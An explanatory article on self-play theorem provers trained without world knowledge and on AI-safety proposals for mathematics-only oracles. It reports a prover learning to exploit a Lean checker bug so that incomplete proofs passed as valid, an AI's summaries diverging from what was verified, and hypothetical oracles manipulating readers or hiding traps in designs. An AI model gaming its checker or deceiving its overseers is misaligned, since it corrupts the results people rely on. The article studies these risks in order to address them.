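# Training theorem provers by self-play without general world knowledge

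## Formal proof as a game, and what it means to lack world knowledge

A theorem prover is a computer program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Engineers build many recent provers by training a large language model on huge collections of human text and then adapting it to mathematics. In a smaller line of research, they skip the human text and give a program the rules of a formal logic. The program improves by attempting problems, having a machine check the results, and training on its own successes. The precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), starting from little more than the rules.

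Some researchers want to know how much mathematics a prover can discover through self-play from axioms alone. Others are interested in safety, because a prover trained this way might be very good at mathematics and still contain no information about people, society or the physical world. Both aims depend on a machine being able to check formal proofs.

### Axioms, rules and a complete small proof

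A formal proof spells out every step, including those that an ordinary proof leaves for other mathematicians to fill in. It is written in an artificial language with an exact grammar. It starts from axioms, which are statements the system accepts without proof, and derives new statements by inference rules. Whether a rule applies depends only on the form of the earlier statements, not on what their symbols mean, so a program can check each step by comparing patterns.

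Hilbert systems, named after the mathematician David Hilbert, are among the most spartan examples. The one below comes from Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, whose prover starts from these rules and nothing else. It covers propositional logic, the logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not". The arrow means "if … then", and ¬A ("not A") abbreviates "A implies a falsehood". There are three axioms:

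- Ax1: A → (B → A)
- Ax2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- Ax3: (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

Each letter can stand for any formula. Ax1, for instance, means that a true statement stays true under a further assumption B. The only inference rule is modus ponens, which derives Y from X and X → Y. Together, the axioms and this rule prove every valid formula of classical propositional logic and no invalid one.

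The formula A → A ("if A then A") is obviously true, but it is not an axiom, so it needs a proof. Ota and colleagues turn the search for a proof into a game played on a stack, a pile of formulas that changes only at the top. Three of the game's four moves, Ax1, Ax2 and Ax3, each put a fresh copy of an axiom on the stack. The fourth, MP, applies modus ponens to the top two formulas. If the top one has the form X → Y and the one just below it can be made to match X, the machine removes both and puts Y in their place. The matching, which logicians call unification, fills in placeholders in the least specific way that works. The player wins when the target is the only formula left.

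Five moves are enough. Each copy of an axiom gets its own letters, to keep the copies apart.

| Move | Stack afterwards, from bottom to top |
|---|---|
| 1. Ax1 | A → (B → A) |
| 2. Ax1 | A → (B → A) <br> C → (D → C) |
| 3. Ax2 | A → (B → A) <br> C → (D → C) <br> (E → (F → G)) → ((E → F) → (E → G)) |
| 4. MP | A → (B → A) <br> (C → D) → (C → C) |
| 5. MP | A → A |

At move 4 the top formula has the condition E → (F → G), and the formula below it is C → (D → C). The two match if E is C, F is D and G is C, which turns the conclusion (E → F) → (E → G) into (C → D) → (C → C). At move 5 the condition is C → D and the formula below is A → (B → A). So C must be A, D must be B → A, and the conclusion C → C becomes A → A.

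A player can also make only legal moves and still prove the wrong theorem. The sequence Ax1, Ax1, MP, for example, leaves D → (A → (B → A)) on the stack. With four moves there are 1,024 sequences of length five, of which at most 54 end with a single formula, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. At length twenty there are about a trillion sequences. Every valid formula is guaranteed to have a proof, but not a short one. Deciding whether a propositional formula is valid is a coNP-complete problem, and no known method for such problems stays fast as the formulas grow. A prover therefore needs a way to judge which moves are promising, and researchers hope a neural network can learn to do this.

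### Proof assistants and the signal they give

Mathematicians who write formal proofs use a proof assistant, software such as Lean, and work backwards from the statement they want to prove, which the software displays as a goal. They rarely apply axioms one at a time. Instead, they type commands called tactics, each of which builds a piece of the proof. A tactic either fails or replaces the goal with zero or more subgoals, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Two tactics are enough to prove A → A. The first assumes A, which leaves A as the goal, and the second closes that goal with the assumption. Other tactics do much more. A Lean (2026) presentation describes one called grind, which combines several reasoning engines with specialist solvers, including one for linear arithmetic over the integers.

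Users also use a library of definitions and theorems that others have entered and proved. Lean's main library, Mathlib, held about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026, many of them generated automatically (Rothgang, 2026, *Introduction to Mathlib*). A prover with access to Mathlib can cite in one step a result that would take a very long time to prove from the axioms.

Lean's tactics, however elaborate, must assemble a full formal proof, which a separate checker called the kernel then checks. According to the chapter *Tactic Proofs* in the Lean Language Reference, a bug in a tactic can therefore produce at worst a confusing error message, never an incorrect proof. The same arrangement makes it safe to attach a neural network, even though most of its guesses may be wrong, because wrong guesses fail and only correct ones become training data.

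A proof checker can grade millions of formal proof attempts by the same standard, without human help. An informal proof needs an expert reader, who is slow, expensive and sometimes mistaken. A system trained against a fallible judge can get better at fooling the judge instead of at mathematics. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) single out automatic checking as what formal mathematics has in common with games.

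The verdict applies only to the statement as written, though. *Validating a Lean Proof*, also in the Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean cannot establish whether this is the statement somebody intended. Failure is also much less informative than success, because when a search runs out of time, the statement may be false or it may be true but hard to prove.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Go was difficult for computers for decades because a game lasts around 150 moves, with around 250 choices at each. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, combined a search with two learned functions, a policy and a value function. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that the policy assigns a probability to each possible move, and the value function estimates the chance of winning from a position. Engineers first trained the policy to imitate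 about 30 million moves by strong human players on an online server. The policy then won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program, and 85% after playing more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. During a real game, a tree search looked some moves ahead, using the policy to suggest which moves to consider and the value function to score the positions they led to.

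Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without human games in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started from random weights and played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design only to predict expert human moves. That network predicted professional moves better, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within 24 hours of starting training. In Go, human examples helped at first but soon resulted in a weaker player. Much of the interest in doing the same for mathematics goes back to this result.

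AlphaZero is the generalized version. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, use one network that takes a position and returns both move probabilities p and a value v. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulated continuations. Each simulation favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that the search has not yet visited much. The share of visits each move ends up with gives a second set of probabilities, π, usually better than p because it reflects some looking ahead. The program plays a move drawn from π, carries on to the end, and scores the game by the rules: z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

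(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the network's initial move probabilities p towards those produced by the search, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network better targets. In chess, a program trained this way overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer world champion, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialized processors generating games throughout. The finished program lost none of 100 games against Stockfish.

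The claim of "no knowledge except the rules" also needs qualifying. Silver, Hubert and colleagues list what they supplied: the rules, which the search uses to simulate moves; a network structured to fit the board's grid; an encoding of pieces and moves; the typical number of legal moves; and a maximum game length. People chose all of these, though none of them is strategy. Any prover that starts "from the axioms alone" also depends on similar choices.

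### Where the analogy with Go breaks down

In formal proof, a stack or a set of goals can serve as the board, an inference or a tactic as the move, and the checker's acceptance as the win. Two features of a game have no counterpart there.

One difference from games is that a prover has no opponent at its own level. In self-play, a beginner plays a beginner and an expert plays an expert, so the difficulty is always about right and the player can learn from almost every game. A prover works on a fixed statement, and if the statement is too hard, every attempt fails and there is no successful proof to train on. Polu and colleagues point out that the prover has no obvious way to produce easier intermediate statements for itself, and they conclude that self-play helps in games mainly by providing a curriculum. To replace that curriculum, they supplied extra statements of varied difficulty. Another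 remedy is to add a conjecturer, a component that invents statements for the prover to attempt. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe the prover and conjecturer as cooperating agents, unlike chess players, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Formal proof also lacks a fixed starting position. Go begins with an empty board, and its rules determine who has won. The rules of logic determine which steps are legal, but not which statement to try to prove, a difference that Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, call crucial and often neglected. The stack machine could generate theorems like D → (A → (B → A)) indefinitely, all of them correct but hardly any useful. Either people choose which statements to prove, or the system needs a criterion for choosing them itself.

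### Five things people may supply

Claims that a prover learned "from scratch" are hard to compare because people can help in several ways. Five inputs matter most: the statements to attempt, proofs to imitate, a library to cite, ready-made tactics or solvers, and pretrained weights, meaning those of a network already trained on a large body of human text or code. The list omits the logic and its checker because every prover needs them. The systems of Polu and colleagues and of Ota and colleagues are near opposite extremes in how much of this help they use.

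| Human input | Polu and colleagues | Ota and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | About 25,000 from Lean's library, plus extra problem sets | None in training; 30 textbook problems for testing |
| Proofs | Human proofs from the library; none needed for the extra problems | None |
| Library | Lean's | None at the start; the system builds its own |
| Tactics or solvers | Lean's | None; the four moves above |
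| Pretrained weights | 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, then 72 billion from a mathematical collection | None; random weights |

A grade on this scale lists which of the five inputs a prover has received, rather than how many. A prover that has a human-written library and starts from random weights has been given very different knowledge from one that has no library and starts from a network pretrained on web text, even though each has received one input.

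### Three meanings of "without human knowledge"

A prover lacks human proofs if it never trains on a proof that a person wrote. It lacks human mathematics if it also receives no problems, library, mathematical tactics or mathematical text from people. It lacks world knowledge if it contains no information about people, society, technology or the physical world. A prover can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting all three, though people often confuse them.

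Two earlier provers, TacticZero and rlCoP, learned by trial and error without human proofs, but as Poesia and colleagues note, they practised on problems that people had written, so they still had some human mathematics. AlphaProof, DeepMind's prover for olympiad problems, also improves by trial and error but starts from a pretrained network. By contrast, a network that started from random weights and trained on every proof in Mathlib would learn a great deal of human mathematics without training on newspapers or other general text. A language model trained on novels with all the mathematics removed would gain world knowledge but almost no mathematics.

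AlphaGo is a borderline case. It learned from 30 million human moves, but it only received board positions, and nobody would say it knew about the world. It did, however, contain information about people. In its second game against Lee Sedol, it played a surprising 37th move. Its engineers could use the policy trained to imitate human players to estimate that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that move. Human proofs presumably also contain information about how people tend to reason and what they find worth proving.

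Which inputs a researcher must exclude depends on the aim. Ota and colleagues wanted to find out whether mathematics can grow from axioms, which requires excluding all five. A researcher who only wants a prover ignorant of the world can be less strict about statements, proofs and libraries, because their subject matter is mathematics, but not about weights pretrained on the web.

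## What proposals ask of a prover that knows only mathematics

The proposals for a prover without world knowledge come mostly from AI safety researchers. These researchers hope for a machine that could do very hard intellectual work but would be poorly equipped to deceive its users. Their proposals differ on what the machine should receive as input, what it should output, and who should read the output.

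Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* develops the most restrictive design through an invented conversation. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard list of axioms for mathematics. Donald Hobson's *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI* allows the machine to output much more. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) use "oracle" in a more modest sense, for a specialist component that a larger AI system consults. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger extends the subject beyond mathematics to include science and engineering, under the name STEM AI.

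| Proposal | The system receives | It lacks | It outputs | People then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's oracle | A theorem that people chose | Facts about people and about its own hardware | A proof, which goes only to a checker; the checker reports 0 or 1 | Learn that the theorem is provable, or learn very little |
| Hobson's prover | Set theory, hand-typed definitions, random statements | Human proofs and ordinary text | Short programs, with theorems about them | Read the programs but do not run them |
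| Sarma and Hay's maths oracle | Computer algebra joined to a proof assistant | Nothing in particular | Calculations and proofs | Use them in research, or to prove parts of an AI system correct |
| STEM AI | Abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics | Any model of people | Solutions, for example to protein folding | Build the technology |

Sarma and Hay are worried about mathematical errors, so they don't propose withholding any knowledge from the system. Computer algebra systems such as Mathematica and Maple calculate quickly but don't prove their results, and they make mistakes in special cases. For example, the general formula for the integral of xⁿ is xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1), but this divides by zero at n = −1, where the integral is ln x. Proof assistants avoid such mistakes but tend to be weak at algebra. Sarma and Hay cite a proof that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards,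 which neither kind of program could finish alone. The proof assistant Isabelle handled the induction, and Maple expanded (x+1)⁵. Sarma and Hay fear that a larger AI system might exploit hidden flaws in a maths component to manipulate its user. Their remedy is a component that gives correct answers, which would work equally well if the component were trained on the whole internet.

### From answering questions to a single bit

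In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice wants an oracle because it sounds safer than an AI that acts in the world. Bob replies that if the oracle is much smarter than its makers and its goals go wrong, it may get around their precautions, for instance by manipulating the person who reads its answers. In response to his objections, Alice isolates the machine, tells it nothing about its hardware or about people, and limits its answers to a few bits.

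Even then, Bob objects to her asking which of two policies would better get the world safely past advanced AI, because an untrustworthy machine could steer events with a single well-chosen bit. He agrees only when people state the theorem in ZF in advance and a checker reduces the machine's proof to 0 or 1.

Only the machine can judge the policy question, so it can choose whichever answer suits it. With a fixed theorem, it can only produce a valid proof or fail to. The worst it can do through its output is withhold a proof it could have given, and people learn little from a failure. Keeping the machine ignorant of people adds rather little to this final design. Bob doubts the ignorance would last anyway, since the machine might work out a good deal from its own code.

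### Asking a prover for programs

Hobson begins with ZFC, which is ZF plus the axiom of choice, and has people type in definitions but no proofs. They define a gradient in terms of limits, limits in terms of inequalities between real numbers, real numbers in terms of sets of fractions, and so on down to the axioms. A generator then produces random grammatical statements, and the model trains by trying to prove or disprove them. This prover gets only part of one of the five human inputs, a library that contains definitions but no theorems.

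Next, people add definitions of how Lisp programs behave. That program X will do Y is now a formal statement like any other. The operators pick a toy problem and ask for short programs that the model can prove solve it, and about which it can prove as many other short theorems as possible.

Such a search would soon fill up with trivial theorems, so Hobson suggests filters meant to leave theorems that are easy to state but hard to prove. One discards theorems that also hold for trivial programs, such as a program that returns its input unchanged. Another discards theorems whose proofs take only a few lines. A third uses a second model with a tenth of the parameters and discards any theorem that the smaller model can also prove.

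People then read the programs and theorems, hoping to learn how to design an AI. Hobson insists that they not give the programs large amounts of computing power, and says they should not even have software installed that could run them. Even if the prover knows very little, a program found this way might itself be a dangerous AI.

Hobson presents no experiment and does not expect the plan to work the first time. The training data looks like a weak point, because random statements that mention gradients may be no more instructive than the stack machine's useless theorems.

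### The argument from lacking human models

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant make the general case for ignorance in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). By a human model they mean a model of what people value or approve of, or of how they think and behave. They write about advanced AI in general and mention theorem proving as one example of a task independent of people. Applied to a prover, the argument runs:

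1. A prover trained only on formal mathematics has no good model of people.
2. Deceiving or manipulating people takes a good model of them.
3. So such a prover has little means to deceive or manipulate its users.

Kumar and Garrabrant are especially concerned with audits. Suppose an AI system designs a city's public transport and experts review the plan. If the system has learned about transport but nothing about experts, a plan that looks good to them probably is good. If it has also learned what experts approve of, it will partly tailor its plans to get their approval.

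Suppose half of all candidate plans are good, and the experts approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved plan is then good 90% of the time. If the system makes its bad plans attractive enough that 80% of them pass, an approved plan is good only 53% of the time. That is barely better than the 50% chance for a plan nobody reviewed, even though the experts still approve 90% of the good ones.

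Proponents also expect ordinary software bugs to do less damage in a system that knows little about human preferences. If a programmer gets a sign wrong and the system pursues the opposite of its objective, it is better for that objective to be about puzzles than about what people value.

Garrabrant has since put more weight on monitoring. Engineers who inspect a network's internals might learn to distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about people. It looks much harder to distinguish a system that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. If a prover is supposed to contain no human model, any sign of one is a warning. Formal mathematics suits this approach because the trainers don't need to give the system human judgements.

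The claim that the prover has no good model of people is the easiest to test by measurement. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. Hobson's random statements should carry less, though people still write the definitions and later ask the questions. Hobson answers that training barely rewards the model for predicting the questions or inferring anything about the questioner from them. That is a reason to expect little leakage, but it does not rule it out.

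A stronger prover might also learn about the outside world. If it had goals of its own, it could usually achieve more of them with more resources, which would give it a reason to learn, and a very capable system might learn quickly from very little information. Nate Soares, whose remarks open *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), takes the more extreme view that good theorem proving is only "a hair's breadth" from full artificial general intelligence (AGI). AlphaZero is some evidence against this, since it became superhuman at three board games without gaining other abilities, but mathematics may demand much broader abilities than Go. Provers built from pretrained language models cannot settle the question, because their broad abilities may come from their pretraining text.

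Even if Soares is right, a brilliant reasoner that has never had any data about people still needs to get that information from somewhere, however able it is. It has few possible sources if its weights no longer change and its only inputs are formal statements. The argument therefore seems most convincing for a prover somewhat better than human mathematicians, and less so for one that is vastly more intelligent.

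The claim that deception requires a good model of people is plausible for persuasion, because the deceiver has to know what the victim wants or fears. It is weaker for an attack on whoever is operating the machine, which might require only a general understanding of agents (things that pursue goals). Hobson's plan deliberately gives the prover that understanding, because theorems about AI designs are partly theorems about agents.

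A prover may also mislead people without modelling them. If engineers adjust the system each time auditors reject a result that looks wrong, then over many rounds they select for results that get past the auditors. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is real but weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges. Hobson's plan includes such a loop, since the operators keep adjusting the filters until the output looks useful. A program that seems profound but is worthless or harmful could survive this process.

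Some dangers do not involve deception. Hubinger expects that the best possible STEM AI would have goals that put it at odds with people, and hopes that the absence of human models would make such goals easier to prevent in practice. He also notes that a system which considers only its permitted subject could still create another system that considers everything else. Hobson's ban on running the programs addresses this danger.

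### Who chooses the theorem

Bob's last complaint about the one-bit oracle in Yudkowsky's dialogue is that it is useless. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved at the time. Bob, speaking as a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI, says its work does not depend on the answer. Most of that work is thinking up theorems. His colleagues rarely know exactly which theorem they want, and when they do, the proof seldom delays them by more than a week. He guesses that if they had owned the oracle from the start, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead and their own field perhaps a month.

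The oracle was safe, but of little use, because people had already decided what it could say. Alice's remedy is to let it suggest theorems, for example by outlining a framework for an AI and proving something about it. This alarms Bob more than anything since the start of the conversation. A machine that proposes AI designs has many ways to influence how people build AI, and it could hide a trap in a design that the accompanying theorem does not cover.

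Hobson's plan is in effect a reply to this. If program design is a formal search, people do not need to know the theorem in advance. They state the toy problem and the filters, and the search finds both the program and the theorems worth knowing about it. That would spare researchers much of the work Bob describes. But the search outputs whole programs with theorems that people did not choose, which is the wide channel Bob objected to.

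Hobson trusts the channel because training has given the prover no reason to exploit it, whereas Bob asks what happens if the prover's goals have gone wrong. The prover's lack of human models doesn't settle this disagreement, because a trap in an AI design can work without exploiting anyone's psychology. The engineers only have to miss it, and engineers often miss flaws in each other's designs.

The filters also leave a good deal of judgement to people. They favour theorems that are short and hard to prove, but nobody needs many of these theorems. Hobson offers no evidence that the filters would favour theorems that give insight into AI.

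In a second plan, *AI that shouldn't work yet kind of does*, Hobson has a language model choose what to ask the prover. Engineers train a prover called ZFCbot on random formulas, or possibly on human proofs as well, and then freeze its weights. They also train a language model on ordinary text, including mathematics papers and discussions of politics and economics, and let it ask ZFCbot formal questions during training. Users then ask the language model for research papers. As a trial, Hobson suggests having it write about logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, with MIRI's own paper left out of the training data.

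ZFCbot could remain ignorant in this arrangement, but the combined system contains a great deal of information about people. A commenter therefore thinks most of the risk comes from the language model. To write a convincing alignment paper from 2045, for example, it might predict who will be writing such papers by then, and it might predict hostile AI systems. Hobson doubts that training would produce such elaborate forecasts, because they would hardly ever improve the model's predictions of its training text. People could also supervise the exchange by reading the theorems without the much longer proofs. However, if ZFCbot also trained on the language model's questions, as Hobson considers, information could pass to it through them, which would weaken the separation between the two systems.

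*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* responds to the claim that provers would not help a field like Bob's at all. It lists possible uses, but counts only two or three as practical with systems likely to exist soon. Commenters object that the hard part of most of the others would be stating the problem formally.

*What comes with cheap math?* (2026) describes a project of about two months in which two researchers studied when one reasoner can justifiably trust another, using a mathematical model based on logical induction. They had Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose AI model, produce most of the mathematics and check it in Lean. The work reached a point where it could keep going, but the paper makes no confident claim that this was faster than the old way. Several times, the AI's summary differed greatly from what Lean had verified. The slow part was human judgement about whether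 the Lean statement matched the explanation, the explanation matched the idea behind it, and the idea matched reality.

This is one participant's account of one project, and the AI was nothing like a prover trained from axioms. The account still supports Bob, because choosing and interpreting theorems took up the researchers' time even though Claude could discuss in English which ones were worth proving. A prover that knows only mathematics could help with less of that work. Similarly, a contributor to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion from the same year, says AI dramatically sped up coding, but calls its taste mediocre and otherwise treats it mostly as a better search engine.

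Hubinger goes further, arguing that STEM AI cannot do alignment research at all, because its safety depends on never reasoning about people, and aligning AI with people requires that reasoning. It might even make matters worse by delivering powerful technology without improving our understanding of how to control AI.

That seems too broad for a prover. Part of alignment theory is about abstract agents and programs, and logical induction, for example, does not mention people. But a prover cannot learn what people want an AI to do by proving theorems. Kumar and Garrabrant accept a version of this point. They write that even if theorem proving were solved, it is unclear how anyone would use the solution to produce a good future, and that someone would have to turn useful tasks into exact problems that do not refer to people.

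### If a checked proof needs no trusted author

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, see no need for a prover that knows only mathematics. They expect AI systems to be knowledgeable, powerful and possibly hostile, but would still use their proofs. No system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and proofs take little effort to check. A checker for the proof language Metamath, for example, takes only 300 lines of Python. People can therefore validate a proof without knowing the aims of the system that wrote it.

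This is right for a theorem that people have fixed in advance, as long as the axioms and the checker are sound. Bob approves of the one-bit oracle for the same reason. Withholding world knowledge from the prover would add almost nothing to confidence in the theorem.

But a proof covers only the properties in its statement. A proof that a program sorts lists correctly doesn't show what else the program does, so someone has to decide which properties to demand. Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing proved software into four steps: discovering the algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. They want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping to ensure it includes every desirable property. People then have to judge the AI's suggestions by reading them, much as the experts judged the transport plan. A system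 that doesn't know what readers tend to overlook cannot deliberately exploit it. The same applies to the programs and theorems that Hobson wants people to study for insight, because a checker can confirm the theorems but not whether the design is wise.

Also, a checker examines only the proofs, not the system that searches for them. A system that understands people and computers might do harm during training or search, whether or not the checker accepts its proofs. Withholding that knowledge from the system gives some protection, as does isolating it.

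The lack of world knowledge matters most for the specification. A prover with no information about hospitals cannot point out that a specification for hospital software omits the night shift. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, such a prover could search for proofs and perhaps write code, but people would have to get the specification right without its help.

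## Choosing the logic, the moves and the checker

A builder first has to choose the logic, the legal moves and the checker that make up the prover's training environment. The logic and the moves determine how long proofs are and how many wrong moves are possible at each step, and therefore whether an untrained network will ever find, by chance, a proof it can learn from. The checker determines which attempts count as proofs, so if it accepts an invalid one, the prover will learn from that as well.

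### Four kinds of environment

The stack machine used by Ota and colleagues is a bare axiom system with four moves and no built-in human proof techniques. It covers only propositional logic, but similarly simple systems can cover nearly all of mathematics. *The Foundations of Mathematics* (McAllester, 2024) defines a theorem as a formula that follows by first-order logic from the nine axioms of ZFC and a large cardinal axiom, which asserts that certain very large infinite sets exist. Proofs in such bare systems tend to be extremely long.

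Poesia and Goodman (2022) built a slightly more generous environment, *Peano*, so that a program could learn school algebra without human solutions. Proof assistants such as Lean were awkward for this because they allow infinitely many valid next steps. A single step can introduce an expression of any size, such as the number you get by adding 1 to 0 a million times. A program can't pick from an infinite list, so it has to write each step itself, and it usually learns to do this from human proofs. An untrained network that typed characters at random would almost never produce a valid step.

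In Peano, each step applies one function or axiom to objects already in the proof, so the list of legal steps is finite. Building a large expression takes several steps. Peano also gives every object a type, such as "number" or "proof that n is even". This rules out many senseless moves, such as taking the union of two numbers, which can be legal in ordinary first-order logic.

Even so, solving x + 1 = 10 takes nine steps. Poesia and Goodman estimate that a program choosing at random would find the shortest solution to x + 1 = 2 about once in a trillion attempts, or roughly one chance in 22 per step. A teacher would subtract 1 from both sides, simplify one side, then simplify the other. With the same odds per step, a random program would find this three-step solution about once in 10,000 attempts.

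A full proof assistant offers large steps of this sort as tactics. *TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) lets its prover use nine tactics in the proof assistant HOL4. Some tactics take theorems as arguments, and the library contains thousands. Others take an expression, which can be anything. To keep the choice manageable, *TacticZero* limits the theorems to earlier ones from relevant parts of the library, and the expressions to variables already in the goal. The proofs the prover found averaged five tactics.

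A special-purpose deduction engine builds in even more technique. For example, the engine in AlphaGeometry, DeepMind's geometry prover, derives the consequences of a set of geometric facts by itself.

| Environment | Legal moves at each step | Length of proofs | Human technique built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare axioms (Ota and colleagues) | 4 | Five moves for A → A; soon far more | None |
| Peano | A finite list, which grows during the proof | Up to nine steps for the simplest equations | Algebraic rules as axioms; arithmetic on particular numbers |
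| HOL4, as Wu and colleagues used it | 9 tactics, some with thousands of possible arguments | Five tactics on average | Simplification, induction, automated logic, a library |
| Geometry engine | Few, because the engine does the routine deduction | Short for the network, often long for the engine | A deduction method for one subject |

### The same theorem by axioms and by tactic

The theorem p → (q → q) shows the difference. It takes seven moves on the stack machine. The first five are the earlier proof of A → A. The sixth, Ax1, puts C → (D → C) on top. The seventh, MP, matches C with A → A and leaves D → (A → A), which is the theorem with different letters. There are 16,384 sequences of seven moves, so a random player has one chance in 16,384 of making these seven in order.

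In HOL4, a tactic called simp proves the theorem in one move, with no arguments. A player choosing at random among the nine tactics picks it one time in nine. Simp rewrites formulas using equations that people have already proved. It replaces q → q with "true", then p → true with "true", which leaves nothing to prove. HOL4 still derives the theorem from its basic rules, but the prover no longer has to search for the derivation.

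The search is short because people worked out in advance which equations are useful and in which direction to apply them, then wrote a program that keeps applying them until nothing changes. Some tactics contain a complete decision procedure, a method that settles every statement of a certain kind. Propositional logic has a simple one, the truth table, which has only four rows for p → (q → q). So a prover can use a great deal of human technique without being trained on any human proofs.

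A prover still has to choose its tactics well. Wu and colleagues tried a single call to metis_tac, a tactic that searches automatically for first-order proofs, on 268 test theorems that were all known to be provable with the nine tactics. It proved only 13. Systematic searches that picked tactics at random also did poorly. A badly chosen tactic can also make a proof harder. For example, simp proves p → (q → p) at once, but induction on p splits it into two separate goals.

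Human-written tactics seem worth using if the prover only has to lack knowledge of the world, even if they contain a little information about how people reason. Poesia and Goodman used none, and had their program build its own tactics from patterns in proofs it had already found.

### MathZero

McAllester (2020), in *MathZero, the Classification Problem, and Set-Theoretic Type Theory*, proposes an environment designed for an AlphaZero of mathematics, with both rules and an objective. The objective is to classify the instances of a concept up to isomorphism, which means treating two objects as the same if they have the same structure. Two finite sets are isomorphic if their elements pair off exactly, so all sets of three things count as the same set. Classifying finite sets therefore leaves one set for each size, which gives the natural numbers.

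That could lead a prover to numbers without anyone giving it a theorem about them. It only partly solves the problem of choosing what to prove, because something still has to choose the concepts to classify.

McAllester wants the rules to be those of a dependent type theory, a formal language in which a type can mention particular objects, as "proof that n is even" mentions n. *The MathZero Project* (McAllester, 2023) compares ZFC to assembly code, the low-level instructions of a processor, and type theory to a high-level programming language. Lean also uses dependent type theory, but McAllester wants a different version, in which every type denotes a set or a class. An object can have several types, so an Abelian group (one where the order of multiplication doesn't matter) is also a group, without any conversion. Two things are equal if they are the same object, whereas Lean defines equality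 using its general mechanism for building types. If two objects are isomorphic, any well-formed statement about one holds for the other. The 2020 paper proves this last property, which could save a prover from repeating the same argument for each copy of a structure.

McAllester also wants to eliminate tactics. He argues that human proofs don't use them and that proof search would be much simpler without them. A proof would use perhaps four constructs, for introducing an object, making an assumption, noting a fact, and proving a statement. The proof of p → (q → q) might then read "suppose p, suppose q, note that q". The verifier has to confirm each noted fact without help, so a weak verifier needs a proof with tiny steps. A very strong one would need only the statement of the theorem.

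The plan is to keep improving the verifier until it reaches that point, using a curriculum of increasingly difficult problems instead of self-play. This is less like AlphaZero than the name suggests, and it reintroduces human techniques. Before training any networks, McAllester intended to adapt methods from SMT solvers, programs that decide formulas combining logic with subjects such as arithmetic. One such method derives f(a) = f(b) from a = b. A tactic might have contained the same method, so eliminating tactics partly moves their contents into the verifier.

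A verifier that changes during training is also risky to rely on. Requiring it to write out a full proof for a small, fixed checker would be safer.

McAllester aimed to release a competitor to Lean in September 2024 and thought, at the time of the 2023 slides, that deep learning had not yet made Lean users significantly more productive. It now has. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines of AI-generated Lean. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes how Lean users checked an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These results show that Lean's foundations don't prevent automation, but they came from AI systems that had already learned a lot of human mathematics. A network starting from random weights might still benefit from simpler moves.

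### Why training finds faults in the checker

During training, a prover learns to repeat whatever the checker accepts. If one attempt in a million triggers a fault in the checker, training makes similar attempts more likely, and if the same trick works on many statements, it soon earns more reward than valid proofs do. The worst faults let through a contradiction, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

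DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, learned such a trick. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explains that the model combined a search command that leaves a gap in the proof with a particular change of types. The version of Lean in use then failed to report the gap and never sent the theorem to the kernel. Lean users found at least three false successes of this sort. The fault was in Lean's front end, the part that processes what users type, and newer versions had already fixed it. Rute didn't know whether anyone had noticed the fault before the model exploited it.

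The kernel itself has had faults too. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, a checker written independently in another programming language.

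The disproof was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, traces the error to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. The old version of nanoda did check that part, but it failed to check a name elsewhere. The proof exploited nanoda's bug with an expression placed in the part that Lean's kernel didn't check. The nanoda developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

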